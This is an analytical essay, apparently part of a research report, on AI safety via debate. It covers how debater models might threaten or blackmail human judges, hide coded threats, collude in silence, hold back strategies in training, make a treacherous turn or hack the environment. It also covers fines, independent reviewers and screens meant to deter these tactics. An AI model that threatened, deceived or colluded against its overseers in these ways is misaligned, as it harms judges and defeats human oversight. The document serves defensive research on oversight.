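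Cross-examination looks more useful against threats than evidence from activations, since a judge can understand the answer to a plain question. Evidence from activations helps only if the judge can follow it and trusts the tools. There may also be no plan to find in the activations, because training can reinforce a phrase that just happened to win. Alice doesn't need to decode the remark to challenge it. She can object that the conference has no bearing on the boiler and ask Bob why he mentioned it. This would expose a clumsy code, but a more careful Bob would pick a remark that is also relevant.

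### Threats in the final turn

Even a rival who understands the threat needs a turn to expose it. Kovařík and Carey observe that a debater who is certain the opponent can't react can get away with much bolder claims. They aren't too worried about this unfairness, because designers can randomise who speaks last or have both debaters speak at once.

Randomizing the speaking order makes the game fair, but it doesn't help anyone expose a threat, because one side still speaks last. In the debates Carro and colleagues ran, both sides wrote each round at the same time, so neither could answer the other's final statement.

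The proposer-critic form has this gap when the critique is the last turn. If Bob's critique contained a threat, Alice would have no chance to point it out. Kenton and colleagues also tried a longer version in which Alice writes a rebuttal, and found that the extra round could make up for a weaker judge. This is encouraging for preventing judge hacking in general, but Bob has no chance to answer Alice's rebuttal.

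One possible fix is a closing turn in which a debater may only quote a sentence and name the rule it breaks. This would make it hard to issue a new threat, but a debater could still easily make false accusations.

### Threatening the rival

Bob could also threaten to hurt Alice if she reports him. In a strictly zero-sum game, this shouldn't work. Anything that lowers Alice's reward raises Bob's, so if he had a way to hurt her, he would use it whether or not she reported him, and she gains nothing by keeping quiet. Repeated debates don't change this much. Irving and colleagues note that in a repeated zero-sum game, a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately.

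Fairly small changes to the rewards can remove this deterrent. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post, gives the example of a debater who spots a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater does better to speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but to stay silent if both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused. That penalty sounds like a sensible way to discourage muddled arguments.

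The same goes for a subtle threat that is hard to explain. The rule also lets Bob threaten to wreck the debate for both of them if Alice accuses him. He would rather not do that, so both benefit if she stays silent. Rewarding both debaters for honesty has a related problem, according to Irving and colleagues. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

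All of this assumes that Alice cares only about the verdict, which training on verdicts doesn't guarantee. One commenter on the forum post argues that a system that wanted anything at all might debate well in order to survive, and such a system would have things to lose outside the game.

The rival debater might also avoid learning to expose threats. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which debaters avoid trying certain highly rewarded strategies, such as a good counterargument they don't want humans to know about, so that training won't reinforce them. An accusation that teaches judges to recognise a useful tactic could be another such strategy. As one check, they suggest training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. They still count the lack of robust guarantees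 as a major gap in their argument.

### When the rival can't explain the tactic

Bob might spread the pressure over six turns, for example by describing burns in one, mentioning an inspector who got sued in another, and complimenting the judge's caution in a third. Alice could say that the pattern is manipulative, but the judge would look back and find six reasonable sentences, none of which breaks a rule. Michael and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both debaters know is wrong, but with so many steps that neither can confidently say which one contains the mistake.

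Shared weights should keep the two debaters about equally strong, but that isn't enough to deter threats if explaining a tactic is harder than using it. In the comments, the forum post's author concedes that hacking a human may be easier than preventing it, even when the debaters are copies of each other. Another commenter finds it at least plausible that the strangest outcomes are easier to avoid than to reach, since random noise doesn't produce them. Neither offers evidence, and which side has the easier task probably varies by tactic.

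A rival finds it harder to criticise a system that is newer or larger than itself. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models produced outputs that were harder to critique, although those models were also better critics. They also cite a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in strength, but every method did worse as the overseen system got stronger.

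Liu and colleagues asked their participants, after the verdict, which side of the debate had seemed biased. Only 30% correctly named the side that was using a manipulative tactic. Those participants were less likely to have voted for that side (48%, compared with 63% of everyone else).

This may be evidence that recognising manipulation protects people. But the question came after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. The 48% is also not all error, since the manipulating side was sometimes right and nobody had told the judges to punish manipulation. Most importantly for the exposure argument, Liu and colleagues left the other side's turns unchanged when they added the tactics, so no debater pointed them out. The result is decent evidence that judges miss a lot without help, but little evidence of how much a rival's warning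 would add.

In training, the judge will often be a model, and the models that Carro and colleagues tested mostly benefited less from debate than people did. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge, but the critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. A judge that barely responds to a valid objection about mathematics might not respond to a valid accusation either. Still, none of these studies showed the judge a threat, and an open threat should be easier to recognise than a mathematical error.

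### When the first success ends the game

So far, this section has treated threats as moves that training can discourage over many debates. Irving and colleagues doubted that this holds in every case. They thought successful hacks might be safely detectable at first. For instance, a debater learning to hack the judge might begin to win every time it spoke first. Developers could notice this pattern, stop training and read the transcripts.

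The deterrence argument doesn't cover a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defect successfully. If the first successful hack frees the system, there is no later debate in which to punish it. A model that has only learned to threaten out of habit is less worrying, because its wins would show up in the statistics. A forfeit does little to deter a model with aims outside the debate, which needs only one judge to give in. Even if exposure stopped 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed is about 63%.

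Flaws in the software raise the same problem. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice hacking the debate environment so that she and Bob both win forever. They say Bob could again win by pointing out what she is doing, but he would give up an endless run of wins for a single one, so his incentive to expose her looks weak here.

Irving and colleagues also describe an uneasy dichotomy in which people are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, but also safer if debate works well enough to correct a sudden, large defection. If no debater ever makes a threat in training, Alice gets no practice at exposing threats, and the judge gets none at recognising or punishing them. Training then can't show whether debate would correct the first threat that appeared. Irving and colleagues conclude that if people are safe only because the debaters are honest during training, the system probably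 isn't stable under large disturbances.

Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training might help, since some of them may still make threats. Irving and colleagues mention such pools as a way to stop debaters forgetting how to point out lies, but say they aren't guaranteed to work. A more direct test would adapt their experiments, in which they assigned one player to lie. Researchers could tell Bob to threaten the judge in a small share of debates, then count how often Alice exposes him and how often the judge rules against him. This would be much better than having no data, although scripted threats are probably easier to spot than ones that a capable system has devised to succeed, and a judge who knows about the drills may be less frightened than she would be by a real threat.

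The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, with Irving as a co-author, instead tolerates some failures. It applies only to low-stakes settings, where ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions before the system is retrained. If one bad decision can cost at most $1,000 and retraining happens every 50 decisions, the loss before retraining is at most $50,000.

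Blackmail could break that limit, because if a system blackmails a researcher into giving it more access, a single decision could do far more damage than anyone had allowed for. In Buhl and colleagues' main argument, the agent stays in an offline datacentre, where it has few ways to influence people, while a second copy talks to researchers directly. They say that this second copy needs a separate safety argument, which would have to address persuasion and blackmail, and their sketch doesn't provide one.

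## Setting the size and the recipient of the penalty

When training can still punish a threat, the designer has to choose how much the offender loses and whether anyone else gains. The minimum penalty is forfeiting the debate, but this takes almost nothing from a debater who was going to lose anyway. Adding a fine can make the penalty large enough to deter that debater too. The size of the fine needed varies greatly with how often threats are caught, and awarding it to the wrong party can give debaters a reason not to report each other's threats.

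### How large a fine deters a threat

The economic analysis of punishment applies fairly directly to debate. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts. This fits self-play, where two debaters with identical weights may behave differently because one has the weaker case.

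The same comparison gives a deterrence condition for debate. (The condition and its numbers are an illustration, not a result from the debate literature.) Suppose that a win pays +1 and a loss pays −1. A debater who argues honestly wins with probability w, and a debater who makes a threat wins with probability s if nobody flags it. Whoever checks for violations flags a threat with probability d and wrongly flags an honest turn with probability f. A flag means forfeit plus a fine F, so a flagged debater gets −1 − F. The expected rewards are:

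Honest play: (1 − f)(2w − 1) + f(−1 − F) = 2w(1 − f) − 1 − fF

Threat: (1 − d)(2s − 1) + d(−1 − F) = 2s(1 − d) − 1 − dF

If d is greater than f, honest play pays better when

F > 2[s(1 − d) − w(1 − f)] / (d − f).

The numerator is what a debater would gain by threatening if forfeit were the only penalty for a flag. The denominator is how much more often threats are fined than honest turns. If d equals f, the fine lowers the rewards for threats and honest turns equally, so it has no deterrent effect. If the checker flags alarming but honest warnings more often than veiled threats, so that f exceeds d, a larger fine makes threats more attractive.

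The table shows the fine required when an unflagged threat wins 90% of the time (s = 0.9).

| Honest chance of winning (w) | Threats flagged (d) | Honest turns flagged (f) | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (forfeit is enough) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 14.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 28.6 |

In an even debate where the checker catches half of all threats, the formula gives a minimum fine of −0.2, so no fine is needed. If honest play would win only 10% of the time, then with the same checker the fine has to exceed 1.4, which is 70% of the difference between winning and losing. If the checker catches only 10% of threats at those same odds, the fine has to exceed 14.2, or about seven times that difference.

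False flags raise the required fine much more when detection is poor. If the checker catches half of all threats, wrongly flagging 5% of honest turns raises the fine from 1.4 to about 1.58. If it catches only a tenth, the same error rate doubles the fine, because honest debaters are then fined half as often as debaters who threaten. The required fine therefore depends heavily on the detection rate d and the false-flag rate f, which are hard to estimate for tactics designed to escape notice.

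According to Becker, people with judicial experience commonly think that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity, though he found no prominent theory that explained why. In the debate model, the probability matters more because a debater caught making a threat forfeits the win and is also fined. With no false flags, the expected loss from threatening is d(2s + F), so raising the detection probability d by 10% raises the expected loss by 10%, while raising the fine F by 10% raises it by less. The difference is large when the fine is small and mostly disappears when the fine is huge.

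Better detection takes more of reviewers' time, however, while a designer can increase F just by changing a number. In Becker's model, too, catching and convicting more offenders takes more police and courts, and he asks how many offences it's worth leaving unpunished. A developer might be tempted to spend little reviewer time on detection and set an enormous fine.

That goes wrong in at least two ways. One is that honest debaters stop arguing. Suppose a debater can concede, which pays −1 and can't be flagged. With d = 0.1 and f = 0.05, a fine just above 16.2 makes conceding better than threatening, so the designer doesn't need 28.6. But at that fine, honest debaters lose an average of about 0.81 per debate to mistaken fines, and any of them with less than a 43% chance of winning does better to concede. The judge would then never hear the arguments of some debaters who were right.

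The model may also hardly ever encounter the fine. If it makes a threat in one debate in 1,000, and the checker catches a tenth of threats, the fine appears once in 10,000 debates on average. Some training methods clip or rescale extreme rewards, and a fine of 14.2 that the software clips to 2 deters no better than a fine of 2. The formula shows which behaviour earns more reward, but not whether the model will learn that behaviour in a reasonable number of debates.

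### Why a losing debater is hard to deter

With no fine and no false flags, a threat is unprofitable when d exceeds 1 − w/s. This threshold is 44% for the even debate, as in the earlier example about exposure, and 89% for a debater with a 10% chance of winning. That debater gives up little by forfeiting, since it would lose nine times out of ten anyway.

A designer can't easily set a higher fine for debaters who are likely to lose, because nobody knows w, a debater's chance of winning honestly, during the debate. If the judge could tell reliably which side deserved to lose, the debate would hardly be necessary. So the fine has to be large enough to deter a debater with no honest chance of winning. This makes the required fine only a little larger than it would be for a debater with a 10% chance. Lowering w from 10% to zero raises it from 1.4 to 1.8 when the checker catches half of threats,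 and from 14.2 to 16.2 when it catches a tenth.

Hopeless positions are common in the proposer-critic form. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the accuracy of Alice, the proposer, peaked at about 75% on new problems, so at that point Bob, the critic, faced a correct solution about three times out of four. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, but his reward was one minus Alice's, so following that prompt would usually earn him almost nothing. The other prompt told him to present the strongest evidence against her solution, which matched his reward. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic and proposer could both win if the critic agreed, so a critic facing a correct solution had something to lose by misbehaving.

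Irving and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem with an example from Go. A player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers the expected final score but raises the chance of winning, and this is rational if only winning counts. They expected debaters under a win-or-lose verdict to do the same. A losing debater might look for a subtle argument with some chance of proving important, which would be useful, but it might also lie or mislead the judge, since that may raise the variance of the outcome too.

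A debater caught making a threat should still lose the debate, even if the judge throws out the answer. Kovařík and Carey mention, as a possible extension of their model, that a judge could ignore suspicious or uninformative debates. If the designer also cancels the rewards for those debates, both sides get 0. A debater with a 10% chance of winning expects −0.8 from honest play, so it would rather make a threat and get caught, and even perfect detection wouldn't deter it.

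### Graded scores

Irving and colleagues suggest changing the penalty for losing by having the judge score the debaters instead of naming a winner. Alice gets a score a anywhere between −1 and 1, and Bob gets b = −a. A risky move that worsens a debater's average result then lowers its average reward.

Suppose Bob can either argue honestly and lose narrowly, scoring −0.2, or try a confusing argument with a 20% chance of scoring 0.3 and an 80% chance of scoring −0.8. If only the winner matters, the confusing argument is better for Bob, because it wins a fifth of the time and arguing honestly never wins. With graded scores, the confusing argument averages −0.58, so Bob does better by arguing honestly.

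Graded scores also give a losing debater something to forfeit. In the earlier calculation, a debater with a 10% chance of winning expected −0.8 from honest play and needed a fine above 1.4 when the checker caught half of all threats. If honest play now earns −0.2, and an unflagged threat still earns 0.8 on average, the fine needs to exceed only 0.2. If the checker catches only a tenth of threats, the required fine falls from 14.2 to 8.2. This seems like a real improvement, but a fine is still needed when detection is poor.

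The benefit is smaller for threats than for gambles because an effective threat raises Bob's average score as well as its variance, so grading alone doesn't discourage it. A debater could also demand a particular score as easily as a win, for example by writing "Give me full marks, or I'll publish your emails."

Scores are also hard to collect. Irving and colleagues said it was unclear how to get smooth scores from human judges, but noted that yes-or-no verdicts can serve the same purpose if they are noisy enough. Kenton and colleagues did something close to this when they asked the model judge eight times and gave each side a reward equal to its share of the votes. A debater with a 20% chance of getting each vote receives 0.2 on average. If they had instead given 1 to the side with the majority and split ties evenly, the same debater would have received only about 0.03 on average, assuming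 the votes were independent. Rewarding debaters by vote share therefore leaves a losing side with more reward to lose. But when the judge gives the same verdict all eight times, the losing side gets 0 under either rule.

Kovařík and Carey use a graded score for questions whose answer is a number between 0 and 1. A debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief. Suppose the question is how likely the boiler is to run for a year without failing. Alice says 0.9, Bob says 0.6, and the judge's final belief is 0.8. Alice gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and Bob gets −0.1.

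Under this rule, neither side can win or lose more than the distance between the two answers, here 0.3. A threat can therefore gain Bob at most 0.6, by moving his reward from −0.3 to 0.3. Because this maximum shrinks as the answers get closer, a given fine deters more when the debaters nearly agree. Kovařík and Carey also mention dividing a fixed reward in inverse proportion to each debater's distance from the judge's belief, which would remove this advantage. If Alice says 0.80 and Bob says 0.78, a judge who settles on exactly 0.80 gives Alice the whole reward, while one who settles on 0.78 gives it all to Bob. Bob would then have a strong reason to shift the judge's belief by just 0.02.

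### Who receives the fine

The designer can deduct a fine F from the offender's reward, and can also add F to the rival's reward. The offender loses F in both cases, so the deterrence condition doesn't change. Adding F to the rival's reward gives the rival more reason to speak up, which matters especially when the rival also has something to hide.

Suppose Alice and Bob have both manipulated the judge, and their answers are equally good. Each can expose the other or stay silent, and exposure always works. A debater who alone gets exposed forfeits and pays a fine of 2. If both get exposed, both pay, but they can't both forfeit, so the judge decides on the answers and each wins half the time. With the fine paid to nobody, the rewards are as follows, with Alice's first:

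| Fine paid to nobody | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| **Alice exposes Bob** | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single debate, Alice does better by exposing Bob whatever he does. If he stays silent, she gets +1 instead of 0, and if he exposes her, she gets −2 instead of −3. The same is true for Bob, so they expose each other and both get −2, though both would have got 0 if neither had spoken up. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

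If the rival receives the fine, the joint gain from silence disappears:

| Fine paid to the rival | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 0 | −3, +3 |
| **Alice exposes Bob** | +3, −3 | 0, 0 |

The two debaters' rewards now always add up to zero, so silence can't help one without hurting the other. Each debater still has a reason not to manipulate, even though the fines cancel if both are exposed, because a debater who doesn't manipulate would collect the other's fine without paying one.

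The difference matters more when debates are repeated. Two debaters might both keep manipulating the judge and stay silent about it until one exposes the other, after which they expose each other in every debate. If the fine is paid to nobody, the debater who breaks the silence gains 1 now and loses F in every later debate. Staying silent is then worthwhile if a debater values the next debate at least 1/(1 + F) as much as the current one. That threshold is a third for a fine of 2 and under 7% for a fine of 14.2. A bigger fine therefore makes collusion easier to sustain, and the designer needs a bigger fine when detection is poor.

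It is unclear whether trained debaters would behave like this. A commenter on the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* says the worry about collusion "over-anthropomorphizes the training process". In their view, if training rewards each debate separately, debaters in a prisoner's dilemma should learn to defect, because defecting earns more every time. The commenter makes exceptions for training methods that don't work this way and for a model that develops its own goals and colludes to achieve them.

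This is a good reply to the repeated-debate argument, but separate rewards can still lead to collusion in other ways. If developers choose among several trained models by their average reward, they would tend to pick the ones that had learned to stay silent, even though nothing in training taught the debaters to cooperate. This can't happen when the rewards always add up to the same total.

Giving the fine to the rival has the drawback of rewarding accusations. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning honestly, the judge would uphold 5% of baseless accusations against Alice, and rejected accusations carry no penalty. If the fine goes to nobody, a baseless accusation is worth 0.09 to Bob, because an upheld one turns an expected −0.8 into a win. If he receives a fine of 2, the accusation is worth 0.19. With a fine of 14.2, it's worth 0.8, as much as raising his chance of winning from 10% to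 50%, so he might well spend the whole debate accusing Alice.

Moderate fines paid to the rival look like the best choice when detection depends on the rival speaking up. Large fines probably do more harm than good. A designer could pay the rival only part of the fine, which would weaken the incentive to accuse, but the two debaters would then jointly save the rest by staying silent.

None of this matters much when a program detects the violation. The word-limit penalty that Kenton and colleagues used reduced the offender's own reward, so the two rewards no longer added up to one. But the program would count the words whether or not the other player complained.

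### The case for strictly opposed rewards

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík argues for keeping the debaters' rewards fully adversarial. He thinks anything that lets the debaters raise their combined reward creates a conflict between exposing the opponent and protecting that combined reward. He suggests testing a proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy, very clever people and asking whether the change would give them a conflict of interest.

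Suppose that, in his example of the hard-to-explain flaw, objecting raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55% unless it confuses the judge, which happens 10% of the time. A debater who objects then wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge 10%. If confusion counts as a draw, the debater's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.09. If confusion means that both debaters lose, it falls to −0.01.

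If the rule is that both debaters lose, a debater gains from speaking up only if their chance of winning was below 45%. Debaters who are even or ahead therefore have no incentive to speak up, and the honest side should often be ahead if debate is working. If the rule is a draw instead, any debater whose chance of winning was below 95% gains from speaking up.

A fine paid to nobody departs less from opposed rewards than a joint penalty does. It falls only on the offender, so an honest debater who exposes a threat loses nothing by it. Kovařík's argument applies fully when both sides have broken a rule, or when both face a fine if the debate turns to threats or manipulation. That seems like a reason to avoid joint penalties altogether and to be careful with fines paid to nobody, but not to reject every fine.

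Opposed rewards also don't guarantee opposed aims. A commenter on Kovařík's post points out that two separately trained systems might learn different stand-ins for winning. One might want a finger near the reward button, while the other wants no electricity to flow through it. They could then agree to unplug the button and push it into the judge's hand. Different beliefs can also lead opponents to cooperate. In his reply, Kovařík gives the example of a person who thinks something is chocolate and an enemy who thinks it's poison. Both will cooperate in getting the first person to eat it.

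Kovařík thinks that most such cases would disappear if the debaters were copies of each other. That is plausible for self-play, but less so when developers pair a new model with an older one or train only one side further. He also thinks that designers must prevent tampering with the button even for a single AI system, without relying on the other debater. A fine can't prevent tampering, because it is part of a reward that the systems have learned to bypass.

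### Rewarding debaters for conceding

Abram Demski reaches the opposite conclusion in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. His proposal addresses manipulation but not threats. By manipulation, he means bad arguments that convince a person at first reading. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. Since a defeater can also be bad, he assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too.

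The judge scores each turn as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it later. A debater gains 1 point for a turn that seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. Points accumulate, and the debate ends at random or when neither side has more to say.

In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and proposes bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first then answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first system gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second system concedes,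 and each finishes with −1. The scores add up to −2, so the game isn't zero-sum.

The extra point is meant to stop a losing debater from continuing to lie. Suppose a dishonest reply would convince the judge, but the opponent will refute it unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability p. If a refutation took away only one point, lying would score 1 − (1 − p) = p on average. That is always better than the 0 for conceding, because there is some chance of having the last word. With a two-point penalty, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, lying scores an average of 0.1 under the zero-sum rule and −0.8 under Demski's.

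Demski's scoring deals with the losing debater more directly than a fine does. A debater who has already lost six points can still lose two more, so it has the same incentives in the tenth turn as in the first. The scoring should also discourage stalling. Kovařík and Carey show that a dishonest debater can keep raising plausible problems that take the honest side a round or more to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience. These problems break no obvious rule, so a checker has nothing to flag, but under Demski's scoring the debater loses two points for each one the opponent answers.

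The rule would also change the incentive to threaten, though Demski doesn't discuss that. Suppose a threat that nobody exposes earns the debater 1 point with probability 0.9, and an exposed threat loses the debater 2 points. Conceding is then better if the opponent exposes more than about 31% of threats and the judge acts on the exposure. Under a forfeit without a fine, the opponent had to expose 89% of threats to deter a debater with a 10% chance of winning. But this comparison makes Demski's rule look better than it is, because it counts only the turn that contains the threat. A frightened judge might keep awarding the debater points in every later turn, taking two points from the honest side each time.

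Demski also argues more generally against zero-sum rewards. He reasons that if one side gives the best answer, the other can only win with a plausible lie, so designers can't penalise lying without interfering with the game. If designers could detect a network reasoning about how to deceive them, penalising it might leave the second debater with nothing to learn. The 2018 proposal partly avoids this problem because both debaters may give the same answer. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the study by Kenton and colleagues, raised the case in which both debaters answer at the same time, and Demski acknowledged that he had overlooked the possibility of an honest draw. His objection applies better to a critic whose only task is to attack Alice's solution.

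Shah's main objection is that the two-point penalty can protect a liar. Suppose Alice opens with a lie, and Bob knows an honest defeater. He gains 1 by using it, then loses 2 if Alice answers with a convincing lie. If the probability that she does is q, his expected gain from exposing her is 1 − 2q. He should therefore stay silent if q is greater than one half, whereas in a zero-sum debate he would at least have tried to expose her. The same calculation, with the roles reversed, was supposed to deter Alice.

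Demski conceded that this was "really bad". The chance of a successful dishonest reply would have to stay below one half in every case, which he called a pretty high bar. He had already noted that if convincing lies are always available, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a debater unsure of its opponent's honesty may resign early to avoid further losses. Early resignations also give the model less practice at refuting dishonest objections, the skill that the later turns should teach.

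If every argument has a convincing reply, including the honest ones, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play, and Shah argued that no score based on the judge's reactions could make honesty the only equilibrium. If some honest arguments have no convincing reply, an honest debater can win an ordinary zero-sum debate by finding one. The two-point rule would be useful only between these two cases, for example if dishonest replies exist but are harder to find during training.

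Demski added a note to his post saying that he had not given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. In the discussion, he concluded that his rule would help only in "pretty weird" circumstances. Nobody in the exchange tested either kind of reward on a model, so the case against his rule is also theoretical. But it is fairly strong, because the penalty that discourages a debater from lying discourages it just as much from telling the truth when it expects a frightened or confused judge to reject it.

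## Enforcing a penalty when the judge is the one threatened

Every fine calculated so far depends on somebody reporting the threat. In the basic game that person is the judge, and Bob can threaten to retaliate if she reports him: "If you rule for Alice or flag this message, I'll publish your emails." The judge risks nothing by penalising a debater for writing too much, but if she penalises this threat, Bob may carry it out.

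This makes fines much less effective. Suppose the judge gives in with probability c, which hands Bob a win worth +1, and otherwise makes him forfeit (−1) and pay a fine F. If he would win honestly with probability w, honest play pays better only when

F > 2(c − w) / (1 − c).

For a debater with a 10% chance of winning honestly, the fine has to exceed about 0.6 if three judges in ten give in, 2.5 if six in ten do, and 16 if nine in ten do. A large fine may even raise c, the chance that the judge gives in. Once Bob has made the threat, the judge's silence saves him the fine, so a bigger fine gives him more reason to frighten her. It seems better to lower c directly, either by making the judge unable to give in or by keeping threats from reaching her.

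### A judge with no discretion

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain power over an opponent by binding themselves. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. He loses $5,000 if he pays more, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A judge could bind herself in a similar way. A threat works only because she can change the verdict in response. If the rules require that a debater who makes a threat loses, and she cannot waive them, Bob gains nothing by threatening her. He then has no reason to do it, as long as he knows about the rule and believes it will be enforced.

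Bob may have good reason to doubt that the forfeit will be enforced. The judge usually still decides whether a sentence counts as a threat, so Bob can aim his pressure at that decision. Someone else, such as the judge's manager, may also be able to overrule the forfeit, and then Bob can threaten that person. During training, the developer loses almost nothing when a debate is forfeited, so it is easy to believe the rule will be enforced. But if a plant is losing money every hour its boiler is idle, people will suspect that the operators would rather bend the rule than throw out an answer they need.

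Bob can also commit first, for example by scheduling the emails to go out at noon so that he can cancel them only if he wins. In Schelling's analysis, the advantage goes to whoever first makes a binding commitment and gets the other side to understand it, so the judge must commit, and Bob must know it, before the debate starts. If each side commits without knowing that the other has, the emails go out and Bob still loses.

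A model in training learns whether the rule holds mostly from its rewards. Announcing that threats always lose has little effect if judges give in 3% of the time. With no fine, a debater with a 2% chance of winning honestly does better by threatening, and training will push it toward threats. Judges therefore have to keep to the rule in practice, even when a threat scares them.

### Moving the decision to someone else

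Schelling pointed out that creditors who hand a debt to a collection agency make themselves unavailable to hear the debtor's pleas or threats. A debate designer can do something similar by having the judge decide only which answer is better. A reviewer whom the debaters can't identify then reads the transcript, only to check whether anyone broke the rules. If the reviewer finds a threat, the debater who made it forfeits, whatever the judge decided.

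The main advantage is that the judge doesn't have to be brave, because Bob loses even if she gives exactly the verdict he demanded. This is probably the most useful change a designer can make during training, and it takes only the reviewer's time.

Bob can still threaten the reviewer, for example by writing "whoever flags this will regret it". But the reviewer is a stranger to him, so he can't mention their browsing history and has to make vague threats, which presumably frighten fewer people. A bigger weakness appears when someone uses the debate to make a decision. The forfeit changes Bob's reward, but a frightened engineer may have restarted the boiler before the reviewer reads the transcript. To prevent this, the reviewer needs the power to delay the decision, which gives Bob more reason to threaten the reviewer.

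In one version, the enforcer never reads the debate. Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, proposed confining an AI system and its human operator to a sealed room, and in the discussion that followed he suggested dividing the room in half. One operator talks to the system. The other watches the first for signs of hypnosis or an attempt to communicate, and can do nothing except end the session. The system could reach the second operator only through the first. However, a person who has decided to give in to blackmail may look calm, so this enforcer would probably miss many threats that someone reading the debate would catch.

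### Screening what the judge reads

A threat works only if it reaches its target, so a designer can have a program or another person read each statement first and hold back any that contain threats. Unlike a forfeit, screening can protect the judge when she has a real decision to make, because she never sees the threat.

When the screen blocks a threat, the debate should end with Bob forfeiting. If he could rewrite the statement instead, he could try one phrasing after another until something passed. If the debate continued with a blank where his turn should be, the judge would guess what was in it and might worry more than if she had read it. Someone should also tell the judge afterwards if Bob might really have her emails, since she may want to warn people or change her passwords.

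A screen could also rewrite every statement in neutral language. This might remove a coded threat, such as the aside about the Harrogate conference, even if the screen failed to detect the threat. But the rewriting might also remove detail that an honest argument depends on.

During training, the debater can also learn to get past the screen. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, and a screening model has the same kind of weakness. Using another copy of the debater as the screen would be especially risky. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model against its own judgments, with no correct answer for comparison, fails for structural reasons, because the model's verdict on an answer it sees need not reflect whether the answer is right. Zhou's paper concerns correctness, so applying it to threats is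 a guess, but a phrase that seems harmless to the model that wrote it may well seem harmless to a copy.

### Keeping statements short

The 2018 proposal relied on short statements to stop a debater from gradually hacking the judge's mind. Later evidence supports length limits against milder tactics. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words prevented the exploitation they had seen in training, but they warn that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. In their human study, Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of sheer length at 11.1 percentage points, the largest of the four tactics, though it wasn't statistically significant on its own.

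But a limit tight enough to exclude Bob's eight-word threat would exclude almost every argument too.

A designer could instead restrict what debaters can express. In the digit experiment from 2018, a player could only reveal a pixel, so there was no way to make a threat. Debaters who may only point to lines in a shared document are nearly as limited, unless the document contains something embarrassing that they could use as a threat. Such restrictions protect the judge much more than a word limit does, but pointing to lines works only for questions that a document can settle.

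In *The "AI Debate" Debate*, Cohen (2020) measures length by a system's horizon, the number of the operator's future replies it tries to influence. He is fairly sure that a system trying to influence only the next reply would never produce a catastrophically dangerous argument, and thinks one with a long enough horizon would very likely try to take over the world. He suggests starting with a short horizon and lengthening it until the system just begins to be useful, but warns that the dangerous length may vary a lot by topic.

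One commenter doubted that even a horizon of one reply is safe. If a system can print unlimited text and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that its operators are about to go on holiday, it might write something that serves the present conversation almost perfectly and also prepares for their absence. Both people in the discussion agreed that a system limited to one word per reply would be useless, though the commenter thought it would probably be safe. Threats are dangerous even over a very short horizon, because Bob needs to influence only the verdict.

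### A frozen model as judge

A model judge has no employer or private correspondence that a debater could use to threaten it. If developers keep its weights fixed during training, as Kenton and colleagues did, they can also test how it responds to threats before using it to judge debates. For instance, they could take a transcript in which Bob gets two of the judge's eight votes, add a threat to his last turn, and sample eight more votes. If he gets five, the judge isn't ready to be used. A human judge would remember the first reading, so the same comparison needs many people.

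A model acting as judge may give in to threats even if it has nothing to lose, because its training text contains many examples of people doing so. The risk is greater if developers trained it to predict human verdicts, since some of those verdicts may have come from frightened people. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting verdicts only from human judges protected by a separate reviewer.

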